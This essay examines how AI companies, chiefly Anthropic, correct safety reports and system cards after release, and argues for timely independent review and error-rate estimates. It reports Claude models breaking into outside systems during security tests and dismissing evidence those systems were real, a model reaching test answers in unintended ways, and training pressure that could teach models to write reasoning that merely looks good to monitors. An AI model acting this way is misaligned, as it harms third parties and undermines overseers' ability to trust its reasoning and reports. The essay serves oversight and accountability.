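Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains a good example of a correction after release. On 6 March, 17 days after publishing it, the company lowered two scores on a web-search test. One fell from 74.72% to 74.01% because an improved check found nine more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. The correction gives both figures and the reason, so anyone who used the old score can see whether the difference matters.

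A one-word correction can change how broad a commitment appears to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally misquoted one of the company's commitments as covering "all future models" above a certain level of capability. Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models", which is narrower. The list of changes shows both wordings, so readers can compare them with the original commitment and see that Anthropic was fixing a quotation.

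Other entries are less informative. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system. The clarification could change how much an overseer trusts the monitoring, but the entry doesn't quote the old text.

Anthropic has also revised an account of why its models misbehaved. On 30 July 2026 it described three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, apparently because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. Further analysis suggested that the models had too readily dismissed evidence that the systems were real. The company also reported a fourth incident, which its first search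 had missed.

Anthropic said it limited its first analysis so it could disclose the incidents quickly. That was reasonable, since the people affected needed to know. But it could have published what the models did and left open why they did it.

Outsiders can't check such an account without the records behind it. In a 2 September letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) told Anthropic that its answers about the incidents were "insufficient" and complained that it hadn't released the logs. Anthropic published one transcript with its later assessment and agreed to give the nonprofit evaluator METR access to many more.

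### When the correction comes after the decision

A correction helps an overseer only if it arrives while the overseer can still change the decision. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't undo what people have already done with it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can no longer withdraw it.

Suppose a test report has a 5% chance of containing an error that should change the decision, a reviewer would catch half of such errors, and a wrong release would do 100 times as much harm as a week's delay. If nobody can undo the release, review prevents as much harm on average as 2.5 weeks of delay would cause, so a one-week review is worthwhile. But if the company would find the error anyway and could then undo 90% of the harm, review prevents only as much harm as a quarter of a week's delay would cause, so a one-week review is not worthwhile.

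Outside criticism can take months to reach the public. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. On 8 May, METR published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim and noted that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. By then Anthropic had already given some customers access to Mythos Preview, a more capable model. We can't say that an earlier review would have changed the decision to give them access, because Mythos Preview had its own risk report and METR may have raised its concerns privately before May.

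Some errors are discovered only after people have come to rely on a system. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Mythos's written reasoning to the reward signal used in training. Overseers read this reasoning for warning signs, and rewarding it could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released.

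According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic called the risk from its models "very low" in February and changed that to "low" in August. The February report hadn't considered the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. Readers could trust the August assessment more, but it came too late for anyone who had relied on the earlier one in the spring.

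Independent review before a decision is slow because the reviewer has to reconstruct someone else's work. An outsider needs permission to see the logs, then has to learn from them which runs failed and why, which the person who ran the test already remembers. For its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the report on 26 October, 67 days later, after reviews by an internal team and by METR. METR's investigation of the 2026 incidents has an initial term of eight weeks. The reports also take time to read; the one from August 2026 has 186 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

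AI can review a draft much more quickly. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and made three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

Mythos 5 noted that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing a report about Claude models. It may also share blind spots with any AI that helped prepare the report. Still, Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. A review is less useful if the publisher leaves no time to act on it.

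### Practical rules

Before an irreversible decision, someone who didn't write the report should check the claims that the decision depends on. If the case for releasing a model rests on three test results, the reviewer should trace each one to the run that produced it and ask how many other runs there were. This would have exposed the reruns in the Epoch AI test. It would also take much less work than checking all 186 pages. But reviewers miss many errors. A manager in a hurry to release a model may also decide that the release is reversible to avoid the review, so the organisation should list its irreversible decisions in advance.

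Anyone who sends a report to overseers should record who received which version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that it covers the 11 February version, dated one day after Anthropic first published the report. Without that date, a reader couldn't tell whether METR had seen a later change. The record also lets the author send a correction directly to the people who used the report and ask whether their decision still stands.

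Such a record will miss people who got the report from a colleague or read a figure from it on a slide. *Practical briefing* (2026), an AI-assisted newsletter, suggests a drill for finding these copies. Staff put a harmless error into a working copy, trace where the copy appears, and note who can correct it in each place. The newsletter reports no test of this drill, but it would take little effort to try.

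Corrections should show the old text, the new text, the date and the reason, and earlier versions should stay available. Anthropic's entry on the Sonnet 4.6 scores does most of this in a few lines. Experiments on belief also support showing the false version alongside the true one. The main weakness is that people who have already read a report have little reason to reopen it, so a list of changes works best with a message to the recipients. Publishers that correct themselves openly may look less reliable than those that don't.

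Finally, publishers and AI companies should measure how many errors they catch and correct. Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they both missed by checking the same report separately and comparing what they found. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so if they worked independently, the second found about half of all the errors, and the total is about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about four that both missed. The number missed is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

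The publisher can estimate the correction rate by having someone recheck a random sample of its reports three months after release. If the recheck finds 20 errors, three of which the publisher had already corrected, the correction rate is about 15%. For a chatbot, the sample would have to come from real conversations, with users' permission. The estimate will usually be too high, since the recheck may also miss errors that nobody noticed in those three months.
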